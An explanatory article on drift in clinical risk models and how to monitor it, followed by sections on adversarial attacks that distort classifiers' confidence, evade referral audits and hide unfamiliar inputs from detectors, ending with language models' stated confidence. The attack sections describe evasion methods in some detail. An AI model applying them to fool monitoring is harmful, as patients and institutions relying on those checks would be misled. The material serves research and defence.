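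Van Calster and colleagues describe a larger drift in EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. In data on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, its average predicted mortality was 5.6% in 2001, when 4.1% of patients died. By 2011 the average prediction had risen to 7.6%, while actual mortality had fallen to 2.8%. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no systematic decline. The predictions rose because patients were older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. Better anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare probably lowered mortality, but a fixed model could not account for them.

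### Why the ranking survives

Suppose a model correctly predicts that two patients have kidney injury risks of 0.20 and 0.50. The hospital then adopts a treatment that halves every patient's odds of injury, so the true risks fall to 0.11 and 0.33. The second patient still has the higher risk, so the AUROC hardly changes, but a rule that treats everyone with a predicted risk above 0.15 now treats the first patient unnecessarily.

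A logistic regression computes risk as

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b·x

where x is the patient's measurements, b their weights and a the baseline. Halving the odds lowers the correct a by 0.69 and leaves b alone. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (2026) calls this *level drift*, which a hospital can repair by re-estimating the baseline. In *structural drift* the correct weights change too, and the hospital has to refit the model. In the paper's data, from intensive-care units in Silesia between 2010 and 2020, 15 of 37 adjusted associations with death differed significantly between eras. Even so, the fitted model showed only level drift, because the changes partly cancelled each other out.

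The *calibration slope* is a common check for predictions that have become too extreme. It compares differences in predicted log-odds with the actual differences, and it should be 1. At a slope of 0.71, two patients whose predicted odds differ tenfold have actual odds that differ only about fivefold.

### Drift in recent hospital data

Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, found that a model can get better at ranking patients while its calibration gets worse. They trained a model on 133,814 visits to an Australian emergency department in 2016 and 2017 to predict which patients the hospital would admit, and ran it unchanged on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023. The AUROC rose from 0.860 to an average of 0.875 and accuracy from 81.4% to 83.0%, but the ECE also rose, from 0.012 to 0.047.

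The hospital would have noticed the difference when planning beds. The sum of all patients' predicted probabilities for a day is the expected number of admissions. On average, this estimate was off by 0.04 beds a day in the training years and by 7.4 beds a day, or about 12% of daily admissions, from 2018 to 2023.

Retraining every six months on all the data so far reduced the average bed error to 4.0 and the ECE to 0.026. Retraining every three months did no better. The retrained models' bed errors still grew over the years. Williams and colleagues point out that recent changes carry little weight in a training set that keeps all the old patients.

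That study was a simulation on past records. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) examined four systems that doctors at one large healthcare organisation were using. None of the systems changed during the 18 to 24 months of observation. In the table, each group of three figures refers to validation before release, the first six months of use, and the period after that.

| System | AUROC | Calibration slope | Delay before the outcome is known |
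|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 | 1 to 3 days |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 | 3 to 14 days |
| Diagnosis in specialist clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 | 2 to 8 weeks |
| Adverse outcomes, from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 | 7 to 30 days |

For the first two systems, the slope had clearly fallen within six months, while the AUROC had barely moved. Staff who tracked only the AUROC would have noticed the problem later. For the system that used scans, however, ranking weakened from the start.

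### Sepsis alerts at the start of COVID-19

Shift can also be sudden. The Epic Sepsis Model, which many US hospitals use, scores patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and alerts staff when the score is high. In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused the alerts after nurses complained that there were too many. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems.

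Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the 24 hospitals had 10,159 patients and 953 alerts a day, so about 9% of patients triggered one. Three weeks after it, they had 6,634 patients and 1,363 alerts a day, or 21%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, and their patients were sicker on average. Losing only patients who never triggered alerts would have left the number of alerts at 953 and raised the share to just 14%, so the later patients, many of them new, must have triggered more.

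Nurses noticed the increase in alerts without any labels, but the increase alone is not enough to determine whether the model had become less accurate. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and many of the extra alerts may have been for patients who were dangerously ill. They add that even correct alerts might have been of limited use, because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis.

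### When only the outcomes change

Alert counts, confidence and measures of how unusual a patient looks depend only on the inputs, so they don't change under a pure concept shift, in which only the outcomes change. The probability that a monitor based on them detects such a shift equals its false-alarm rate. The same is true of ensembles and of the autoencoders that did well on intensive-care records.

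Suppose a model predicts kidney injury for 1,000 patients, and doctors review every case where its confidence is below 80%. Its confidence is 95% for 800 patients, and it is wrong about 40 of them. Its confidence is 70% for the other 200, and it is wrong about 60. Doctors therefore review those 200 cases and never see 40 of the 100 errors.

The hospital then introduces a drug that damages the kidneys of some patients who used to be at low risk. The model's inputs don't include the drug. Errors among the 800 confident predictions rise to 160, while errors among the others stay at 60. The model's confidence and the number of referrals don't change, but the rule now misses 160 of 220 errors. In this correlated failure, the error rate rises from 0.10 to 0.22 and the miss rate rises with it, from 0.40 to 0.73.

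Real drift usually changes the inputs as well. In the Australian data, a classifier distinguished visits in the training years from later ones with an AUROC of 0.70. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (2025) reports that a monitor that didn't need labels detected changes in admission sources and laboratory tests, among other things, in the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Updating the model when the monitor detected drift improved the model's predictions during the pandemic.

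But a change in the inputs may be a poor guide to the outcomes. Judging by the inputs, deaths should have risen in the EuroSCORE data, but mortality fell. *TRIAGE* (2026), a set of recommendations for evaluating medical AI, suggests tracking confidence and predicted risks while outcomes are unavailable, and periodically testing the model on new patients. Only the testing can catch a pure concept shift, because confidence and predicted risks depend only on the inputs. Unlabelled data cannot establish a model's accuracy without further assumptions.

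### How many outcomes an audit needs

Recorded outcomes provide an independent check on a model's predictions because they don't come from its calculations. A hospital can draw a random sample of cases, find out what happened to the patients, and compare the outcomes with the predictions. Detecting a smaller decline in calibration requires a larger sample.

Suppose a model used to be right 90% of the time and the hospital wants to know if accuracy has fallen to 80%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall. The usual approximation for the number of cases is

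n = [(1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

where p₀ is the old accuracy and p₁ the new one. The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the points of the normal distribution that correspond to a 5% one-sided error and 80% power. With p₀ = 0.9 and p₁ = 0.8, the square roots are 0.3 and 0.4, and n = (0.830 / 0.1)² ≈ 69.

Because errors come in whole numbers, 69 cases are slightly too few in practice. An alarm set at 12 or more errors has a 4% chance of a false alarm and a 75% chance of detecting the fall. At 11 or more, the chances are 8% and 84%.

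Smaller declines take much larger samples to detect. A fall from 90% to 85% takes about 253 cases, and one from 90% to 88% takes about 1,470.

Accuracy would also be the wrong measure for the drift that Davis and colleagues found, because when injuries become rarer, a model that predicts "no injury" for almost everyone becomes more accurate even as its stated risks become too high. The hospital should instead compare the predicted number of injuries with the actual number. By the same formula, distinguishing a rate of 6.2% from a predicted 7.7% takes about 1,830 admissions, of which about 113 would involve an injury. This is consistent with a rule of thumb, cited by Van Calster and colleagues, that testing a risk model on new patients requires at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome.

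### Checking repeatedly without false alarms

These sample sizes are for a single test. If a hospital tests an unchanged model on a fresh sample every month, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46. If it instead retests a growing pool of cases, the tests share data and the risk rises more slowly. But *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) points out that a false alarm still becomes certain eventually if the testing never stops.

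An *anytime-valid* test avoids this by treating the evidence as winnings in a fair game. The hospital starts with one imaginary unit of money. After each labelled case, it multiplies its money by 2 if the model was wrong and by 8/9 if it was right. These are the ratios of the chance of each result at 80% accuracy to its chance at 90% (0.2/0.1 and 0.8/0.9). As long as accuracy is 90%, the average multiplier is

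0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1

so the hospital neither gains nor loses on average. In such a game, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20, however long it lasts. If it were higher, a gambler could make a profit on average by stopping at 20, which is impossible in a fair game. The hospital can therefore check after every case and raise an alarm at 20 units, with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. If accuracy is 80% from the start, the money reaches 20 units after roughly 75 cases on average, close to the 69 needed for a single test.

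This simple version has two weaknesses. The hospital must decide in advance which decline to bet on, and a long period of good performance uses up the money. After 100 cases with 10 errors, only about 0.03 units are left.

Farran's method, PITMonitor, deals with both. For each case, it computes the probability the model gave to outcomes at or below the actual one. If a model predicts a hospital stay of five days with a standard deviation of two, and the patient stays seven, this value is 0.84. The method then ranks each new value among the earlier ones. As in conformal prediction, every rank is equally likely if nothing has changed. After a change, the ranks start to cluster. The bet favours the ranges where past ranks have fallen most often, so it gains when ranks cluster.

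To allow for a change at any time, the method divides the starting unit into stakes that enter the game one by one. Case t adds a stake of 1/(t(t + 1)), and all the stakes together add up to one unit. If e(t) is the payoff on case t, the money M develops as

M(t) = e(t) × (M(t − 1) + 1/(t(t + 1)))

and the alarm again comes at 20 units.

Farran tested the method on artificial data, using a neural network that predicts a number. Each of 10,000 runs had 2,500 cases before the change and 2,500 after it. The table compares the method with ADWIN, an older method that adjusts the length of the period it examines. The delays are the average number of cases between the change and the alarm.

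| Method | False alarms | Changes detected | Delay, sudden | Delay, gradual | Delay, local and spreading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PITMonitor | 3.8% | 96.2% | 77 | 189 | 1,919 |
| ADWIN | 0.9% | 99.1% | 27 | 27 | 115 |

PITMonitor and ADWIN both detected the change in every run in which they had not already given a false alarm. ADWIN did better than PITMonitor on every measure. Four of the six other methods in the comparison, all with default settings, gave false alarms in about 90% of runs or more. PITMonitor's guarantee on false alarms holds however long the monitoring lasts. ADWIN's covers each period it examines but not the whole stream, so its false alarm rate of 0.9% might rise over a longer stream.

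The guarantee also means that detecting a change after a long stable period takes stronger evidence, because later stakes are tiny (about a millionth of a unit for case 1,000). The method raises an alarm if calibration improves, but not if a model was badly calibrated from the start and stayed that way. Hospital risk models usually predict whether something will happen rather than a numerical outcome. Farran describes a way to handle outcomes with few possible values, by breaking ties at random, but did not test the method on such outcomes.

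### Late, altered and missing outcomes

All these tests require waiting for the outcomes. The diagnostic system in Kopanitsa's study made 96,000 predictions in 18 to 24 months, with outcomes arriving after two to eight weeks. With an eight-week delay, it would have made 7,000 to 10,000 more predictions before staff learned whether a given one was right. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* (2025) gives the example of a model that predicts death within six months, where the wait is at least six months.

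Kopanitsa suggests watching the data feed in the meantime. Worse calibration was more strongly correlated with missing or late inputs than with changes in the patient population. Staff can see these input problems as soon as the model runs, and detecting them does not depend on the model's weights. The evidence is correlational and comes from four systems. A concept shift also may not affect the data feed.

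A useful alert changes the outcome it predicts. Suppose a model correctly predicts that each of 100 patients has a 40% risk of deteriorating without treatment, and the hospital treats everyone above 30%. If the treatment prevents half the cases, 20 patients deteriorate instead of 40, and the model appears to overpredict when the hospital audits it. If the hospital then halved the predictions, similar patients would fall below the threshold and go untreated, and 40 in every 100 would deteriorate. Van Calster and colleagues note that nobody can observe what would have happened to treated patients without the treatment. Some hospitals run a *silent trial* before release, in which staff don't see the model's predictions, so its alerts cannot affect the outcomes. This is no longer possible once doctors start using the model.

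Often only some cases get a reliable label. In the example of the kidney drug, suppose the hospital learned the true outcome only for the 200 patients whom the rule referred. It would find 60 errors, the same number as before, because all the new errors are among the 800 patients whom nobody reviewed. A small random audit of those 800 would be far more informative. If the hospital checked 28 of them and raised an alarm at four or more errors, it would have an 84% chance of detecting the rise in their error rate from 5% to 20%, and the chance of a false alarm would be just under 5%.

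The labels can be unreliable. Van Calster and colleagues cite a study in which seven radiologists checked 100 chest X-rays for pneumonia and all agreed on only 52. For the sepsis system in Kopanitsa's study, the label is a doctor's diagnosis. An alert may well prompt a doctor to look for sepsis and diagnose a case that would otherwise have gone unrecorded, which would make the alerts look more accurate than they are.

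### What the US regulator asks of makers

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has so far set out its expectations for monitoring mainly as recommendations. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on managing AI-enabled medical devices throughout their use. Under the guidance, makers are encouraged, and increasingly expected, to monitor performance after release and look for problems such as drift, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*. The guidance was still a draft in October 2026, when the FDA made finishing it a top priority for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

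The FDA's final guidance from August 2025 covers planned updates. A maker can describe future changes to a model in a *predetermined change control plan* when it applies for authorisation. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that a change to an approved device needs no further application if it follows the plan and the device remains safe and effective. Regular retraining, like that in the Australian study, could be part of such a plan. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises makers to tie each foreseeable update to procedures for data, testing and monitoring, and to carry it out exactly as planned. The FDA's recommendations on what to put in a plan are not binding.

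The FDA is still working out how to measure performance in use. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* lists the questions the agency has put to the public, including which metrics and time periods to use, when human experts should review results, and how to include patients' outcomes. In August 2026, the agency asked for comments on how to monitor devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, reports that the agency has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices without a central way to track how they perform in hospitals, and has now signed a contract to develop one.

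## Inputs altered on purpose to mislead a model's confidence

Attackers can deliberately change a model's inputs, which none of the shifts so far involved. The best-known result is the *adversarial example*, an input altered, often too slightly to see, so that a network gives a wrong answer. Another kind of attack changes only the network's confidence and leaves its answers the same. It lowers confidence in right answers and raises it in wrong ones, so a rule that refers low-confidence cases to people sends them the right answers instead of the wrong ones.

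*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) gives the example of a lender that grants loans only when its model is confident that the applicant will repay. Someone who wanted to bankrupt the lender could raise the model's confidence in applicants it wrongly expects to repay and lower its confidence in the others. Staff who track accuracy would notice an ordinary adversarial attack but not this one, because it leaves accuracy unchanged. *Towards Certification of Uncertainty Calibration under Adversarial Attacks* (Emde, Pinto and colleagues, 2024) points out that a lender that monitors calibration might take its model out of service if calibration suddenly got worse, so another attacker might worsen calibration to get the model withdrawn.

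Attacks on a model's confidence can work with smaller alterations than attacks that change its predicted class. Changing the class requires moving the input across the boundary between two classes, while changing the confidence only requires moving it towards or away from that boundary. An attack on confidence also does some damage as soon as the model becomes more confident in one wrong answer than in one right answer.

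### The risk-coverage curve

The *risk-coverage curve* shows a selective model's risk, the error rate among the cases it answers, at every level of coverage. The area under the curve, or *AURC*, is the average of those risks. For n answers sorted from most to least confident,

AURC = (1/n) Σ r(i)

where r(i) is the error rate among the i most confident answers. Lower is better. Jaeger and colleagues' benchmark used the same average.

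Suppose a model gives five answers and only the least confident one is wrong. The risks are 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0.2, and the AURC is 0.04. If an attack makes the wrong answer the most confident one, the risks become 1, 0.5, 0.33, 0.25 and 0.2, and the AURC is 0.46. Accuracy is 80% in both cases.

The AURC also depends on accuracy. With an error rate e, ordering the answers at random gives an AURC of about e, and putting all the wrong answers first gives e(1 − ln e). For a network with 76% accuracy, these values are 0.240 and 0.582, and a perfect order gives 0.031.

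### Results on ImageNet

Galil and El-Yaniv attacked networks on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. In their main experiments, the attacker could not see inside the target network and had to prepare the alterations on other networks instead. The table gives the AURC multiplied by 1,000. The two limits on the alteration are fractions of the full brightness range.

| Target | No attack | Changes up to 0.5% | Changes up to 5% |
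|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 69.9 | 436.9 | 456.6 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 69.1 | 185.1 | 300.9 |
| VGG16 | 80.5 | 207.8 | 298.2 |
| VGG16 with dropout | 86.1 | 188.9 | 261.1 |
| Five ResNet50s, different stand-ins | 63.8 | 182.1 | 290.8 |
| Five ResNet50s, matching stand-ins | 63.8 | 279.1 | 381.0 |

ResNet50's accuracy stayed at 76.01%, but its AURC rose to almost twice the 240 that a random order would give. Random selection would therefore have been a better way to choose which pictures to refer than the model's confidence.

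Attackers who could see inside the network did even more damage. With changes of up to 0.5%, EfficientNet-B0's AURC reached 553, against a worst possible value of 558, and almost all of the answers in its most confident 20% were wrong. Changes of at most 0.05% raised the AURC to 292, but an ordinary image file stores brightness in steps of about 0.4%, so saving the picture would erase them.

A network trained to decide which cases to refer was also vulnerable. On CIFAR-10, the error rate among the answers it accepted rose from 0.12% to 7.96% under attack. With no referral, the error rate would have been 5.17%.

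### What an audit would find

An audit can detect this attack by checking the model's confident answers against their labels, but not by measuring only overall accuracy, which the attack leaves unchanged. If 5% of a model's confident answers are normally wrong, the chance that three randomly chosen ones are all wrong is 1 in 8,000. Under the strongest attack on EfficientNet-B0, it would be close to certain. As in the audits of hospital models, the labels provide an independent signal.

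The experiments altered every picture, which makes the attack easy to find in an audit of the error rate among confident answers. A borrower who altered a single application would hardly affect that rate. A large attack might also show up in the number of referrals, because most answers are right and lowering confidence in them would push many below a fixed threshold. An attacker could avoid this by altering only the inputs that the model gets wrong.

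The attacker has to know which of the model's answers are wrong. Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge this as a weakness of the method, although an attacker could use another accurate model to make a good guess. The attacker also needs a way to alter the digital input, which is easier for someone submitting files to a lender than for an outsider targeting a hospital's scans.

### Why ensembles and dropout give limited protection

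Networks trained on the same data tend to respond to the same alterations, just as they tend to share errors in ordinary use because of their similarity. Averaging an ensemble's outputs dilutes effects specific to one member, but not effects that all members share. Suppose an alteration prepared on one member of a five-network ensemble lowers that member's confidence by 0.30. The average confidence falls by only 0.06 if the other four are unaffected, but by 0.14 if the confidence of each falls by 0.10.

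The results fit this explanation. The attack on the ensemble did more damage when the stand-ins were also ResNet50s than when they had other designs. The attacks on single networks used ten ResNet50s as stand-ins, and ResNet50 was the worst affected of the five single networks tested.

Adding models to an ensemble helped mainly against very small alterations. When the attacker had full access and alterations were limited to 0.05%, the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC, where lower is better) was 269 for one ResNet50, 155 for an ensemble of five and 134 for an ensemble of ten. With a limit of 0.5%, the figures were 555, 523 and 511.

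Dropout's copies of one network are even more alike. Dropout lowered VGG16's AURC under the strongest outside attack from 298 to 261, about what a random order would give. Using 30 passes instead of 10 made almost no difference.

### Raising or lowering confidence on every input

*Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) considers attackers who don't know which answers are wrong. In an *overconfidence attack*, the attacker lowers the model's uncertainty on every input so that the system accepts cases a person should have checked. Raising it instead, so that the system refers far too many cases to staff, is an *underconfidence attack*. The paper's experiments tested only overconfidence attacks.

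On CIFAR-10, these attacks greatly reduced uncertainty without reducing accuracy. Changes of up to 8/255 of the brightness range (about 3%) reduced the variance between the members of a five-network ensemble to around a millionth. When dropout was built into the training, the variance started at a similar level but fell only to around a ten-thousandth. Ledda and colleagues therefore judged ensembles the least robust method and dropout the most robust.

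This doesn't contradict the 2021 results, which showed that an ensemble is more robust than a single network but did not include a comparison of ensembles with dropout on the same architecture. The two studies also measured different things, and variance can fall on every input without changing the AURC if the inputs stay in the same order. Dropout may have kept more of its variance because its random switching produces differences that no fixed alteration can fully remove.

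Ledda and colleagues mixed 600 CIFAR-10 pictures with 900 from CIFAR-100, whose classes the networks had not learned, and altered the CIFAR-100 pictures. As the alterations grew, the uncertainty methods began to reject familiar pictures before unfamiliar ones. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) reports the same weakness in variational inference. Small changes to the inputs severely reduced a network's ability to use its uncertainty to tell handwritten digits from unfamiliar characters.

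Researchers once hoped they could use uncertainty to detect ordinary adversarial examples. In one early test that Ledda and colleagues describe, a threshold on dropout variance caught 96% of them on CIFAR-10, with 1% false alarms. A later attack designed to evade the threshold succeeded 98% of the time, though it needed large alterations.

Attacks meant only to change a model's answer can also lower its uncertainty. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) tests CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, on 16 datasets. Under three strong attacks, accuracy and uncertainty both fell on most datasets. This is correlated failure, since a threshold on uncertainty would refer fewer cases as more answers became wrong.

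Attacks can also distort the confidence of models that don't process images. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) presents attacks on networks that classify linked items, such as the members of a social network. These attacks change the networks' confidence but not the predicted classes. Language models that state their confidence in words are also vulnerable. In *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks* (2025), attacks increased GPT-4's expected calibration error in most cases.

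### Whether adversarial training helps

The usual defence against adversarial examples is *adversarial training*, which trains a network on inputs altered to cause as much error as possible. Galil and El-Yaniv tested one network trained this way and found no significant protection. In *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024) tested 23 such networks and concluded that they resist attacks on uncertainty without any special defence.

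Their explanation is that adversarial training makes networks underconfident. Suppose there are two classes and the true probability of the first is z. Ordinary training, with unlimited data, leads the network to predict z. If an attacker can shift the predicted probability by β, the best prediction under adversarial training is

α = z − β(2z − 1)

With z = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the network predicts 0.74, so an attacker must raise the prediction by more than 0.16 to make the network overconfident. The derivation assumes that training reaches an ideal balance between network and attacker, and Ledda and colleagues offer it as a guide rather than a complete theory.

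The experiments partly confirm this. Most of the 23 networks were underconfident before any attack. After an overconfidence attack, only five of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks had average confidence above their accuracy, none by more than 6 percentage points. On ImageNet, the four newer architectures remained underconfident, but the four ResNets became overconfident by 12 to 28 points. The CIFAR-10 network with the best score may be less robust than it seems, because its design interferes with the kind of attack used to test it.

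The 2021 result conflicts with the 2024 result less than it seems to. It comes from one adversarially trained network, Galil and El-Yaniv's version of EfficientNet-B0, which was built with a method for improving recognition of ordinary pictures. The 23 networks tested in 2024 came from a public collection of networks chosen for their robustness. Under an outside attack with changes of up to 0.5%, adversarial training lowered the AURC from 185 to 127. With changes of up to 5%, the adversarially trained and ordinary versions had nearly the same AURC, 296 and 301.

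The 2024 study also left open whether those networks still rank right answers above wrong ones. If an adversarially trained network gives right answers a confidence of 0.70 and wrong ones 0.55, an attacker who can shift each by 0.10 can lower the right answers to 0.60 and raise the wrong ones to 0.65, reversing the order. In an ordinary network with confidences of 0.95 and 0.60, even a shift of 0.15 would not reverse the order. A network whose confidence moves less is therefore not necessarily safer for referral. Measuring the AURC of the 23 networks under an attack like the one from 2021 would show whether their ranking holds.

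Emde and colleagues' results for calibration are also mixed. They used attacks that left the answers unchanged and measured the ECE with equal numbers of predictions in each bin. On ImageNet, the ECE rose from 3.7% to 47.2% for an ordinary ResNet50, but only from 9.0% to 13.5% for an adversarially trained one. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 3.1% to 18.8% for the ordinary network and from 20.7% to 25.6% for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's ECE rose less, but even before the attack it was higher than the ordinary network's ECE under attack.

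*A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) reports that an adversarially trained model had seemed robust to standard attacks, but attacks aimed at entropy exploited its poor calibration.

Adversarial training seems to limit how far an attacker can move a model's confidence, especially in newer architectures, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary images. The three adversarially trained ResNet-50s in the 2024 study were 56% to 64% accurate on ordinary ImageNet pictures, compared with 76% for the ordinary ResNet-50 in 2021. The adversarially trained models' underconfidence would also cause unnecessary referrals.

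Some newer defences train models directly against errors in confidence. *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026), for example, describes training a network that outlines objects in pictures on alterations chosen to make it confident and wrong, or uncertain and right.

### Limits that an attacker cannot exceed

A defence that withstands known attacks may still fail against a better one. *Certification* aims to prove a limit on the effect of every alteration up to a given size. A common method is to have the network classify many copies of a picture, each with different random noise, and return the most common answer. A small alteration can shift the results only slightly, and one can calculate the maximum shift.

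Emde and colleagues extended this from single answers to calibration. They begin with a lower limit l and an upper limit u on the confidence of each answer. The squared gap between confidence and correctness is largest when every right answer is at its lower limit and every wrong one at its upper limit, so the worst possible Brier score for the predicted class is

(1/N) × [Σ (1 − l)² over right answers + Σ u² over wrong answers]

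Suppose a model gets 80% of answers right, each with a confidence of 0.9, and the rest wrong, each with a confidence of 0.6. An attacker who can shift each confidence by up to 0.1 can raise the Brier score from 0.08 to at most 0.13.

The ECE has no such formula because an alteration can move a prediction from one bin to another. Emde and colleagues search numerically for its worst value but may miss it, so their result is an approximation, not a strict guarantee. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10. The size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values. Certified accuracy is the share of answers that are right and provably stay right. The last column shows results for networks also trained on attacks aimed at calibration.

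| Size of alteration | Certified accuracy | Worst ECE found, adversarial training | Worst ECE found, calibration attacks added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 27.8% | 27.2% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 49.3% | 42.2% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 56.4% | 47.1% |

An alteration of size 0.50 amounts to changing every colour value by about 2 of its 255 steps. Even with the extra training, the worst ECE at that size is over 40%, which is far too high for a referral threshold. On ImageNet, the extra training gained only 1% to 2%.

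Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues (2026), in *CalCErt*, developed limits for medical images that require no retraining. For each confidence bin, the calibration error under attack should be at most

|acc − conf| + √(ln(2/α) / 2m) + L × R

The first term is the error measured on m unaltered images. The second accounts for sampling error and is 0.14 for 100 images when α is 0.05. In the third, R is the size of the alteration and L is an estimate of how steeply confidence can change.

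In tests on eight collections of medical images similar to the training images, the limit held in 90% to 99% of bins for vision transformers, but it was often loose, typically 0.3 to 0.5 above the measured error. It held less often on three collections whose test images differed from the training images. For a convolutional network, the share of bins where it held fell from at least 95% on similar images to between 23% and 57% on different ones, depending on the attack.

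These limits are not strict guarantees either, because Fillioux and colleagues estimate L from the slope at the original image, and the slope may be steeper nearby. The sampling term also doesn't cover correct answers that an attack makes wrong.

*Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) reports that prediction sets are more likely to contain the true answer under a later attack if their threshold was set on suitably altered images. It also reports that adversarial training can make the sets smaller.

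### Hiding unfamiliar inputs from a detector

An attacker can also target a separate detector meant to flag unfamiliar inputs. *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (2020) showed that several standard detectors failed badly under very small alterations. Researchers then proposed more robust detectors, but *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) found that almost all of them did worse than guessing on CIFAR-10 once an attack could change each brightness value by up to 8/255. Earlier tests had used smaller alterations or attacked the classifier instead of the detector.

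Adversarial training on familiar images alone teaches a network to keep accepting a familiar image after a small alteration, but not to keep rejecting an altered unfamiliar one. Azizmalayeri and colleagues therefore trained a detector on altered images of both kinds, along with artificial examples of unfamiliar data. It was much more robust than earlier detectors. They also found that accepting altered familiar images can conflict with rejecting altered unfamiliar ones, because a wider margin around the familiar data leaves less room to reject unfamiliar images close to it.

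*Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (2024) also uses artificial examples of unfamiliar inputs. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that training against one type of attack helped against others.

*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) proposes a detection method that needs no retraining. It scores 25 noisy copies of each image and takes the median. If an image already looks familiar and its copies' scores agree closely, the method increases its score. Under the strongest attack on CIFAR-10, plain confidence had a detection AUROC of 0.04, meaning that altered unfamiliar images almost always looked more familiar than truly familiar ones. The new method raised this to 0.53, which is close to guessing.

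Adding more noise to the copies improves robustness up to a point but makes detection worse when there is no attack. The table shows this for a detector based on a form of entropy.

| Noise level | AUROC without attack | AUROC under the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.50 |

Stoica and colleagues also tried an attack designed for the complete method, and it did slightly less damage than the one aimed at the original score. They concede that detectors with adversarial training may still do better against stronger attacks. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, their method accepted 90% of the altered unfamiliar images using plain confidence, and 82% using the best of the four scores they tried.

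## Language models that state their own confidence

An image classifier divides its probability among a fixed list of classes, but a language model writes text and has no such list, so its users have to decide what to count as its confidence. They can use the probabilities it assigned to the words it wrote, ask it for a percentage, check how often it gives the same answer when asked repeatedly, or train a small classifier on its internal activations. These methods differ in the resources they need and in how much they depend on the process that produced the answer they are meant to check.

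### Four ways to measure it

A language model produces one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a softmax over its whole vocabulary. The usual summary for an answer of n tokens is the geometric mean of their probabilities:

c = (p(1) × p(2) × … × p(n))^(1/n)

The geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities takes little extra computation if the provider reveals the probabilities, but it partly measures how predictable the wording is. Suppose a model writes a 100-token answer in which 99 tokens have a probability of 0.99 and one, the year of a battle, has 0.30. The geometric mean is 0.98, although the only fact in the answer is probably wrong. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization Are Different Facets of Miscalibration* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds that different strings can express the same answer. If a model gives "Canberra"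 a probability of 0.5 and "It's Canberra" 0.4, neither figure is its confidence that the answer is Canberra.

The probabilities of the final answer's tokens alone don't help measure confidence when a model reasons in writing first. Once the model has reasoned its way to C, it is almost certain to write "C", whether or not C is right. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, ran into this problem when they compared token probabilities with stated confidence.

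Kadavath and colleagues made an early attempt to avoid the wording problem in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). According to *Confidence Before Answering* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026), Kadavath's group prompted models to label an answer "true" or "false" and used the probability of "true" as the confidence. Most later results were less encouraging than the 2022 paper's title suggests.

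A *stated confidence* is a number the model writes when prompted to rate its confidence in an answer. This works with any model and adds only a few tokens. But the same weights produce the answer and the number, usually with the answer already in the context, so a false belief can affect both. The numbers are also coarse. In one of Michael and colleagues' tests, models that don't reason at length gave a multiple of 5% in 91% of cases, and reasoning models did so in 61%.

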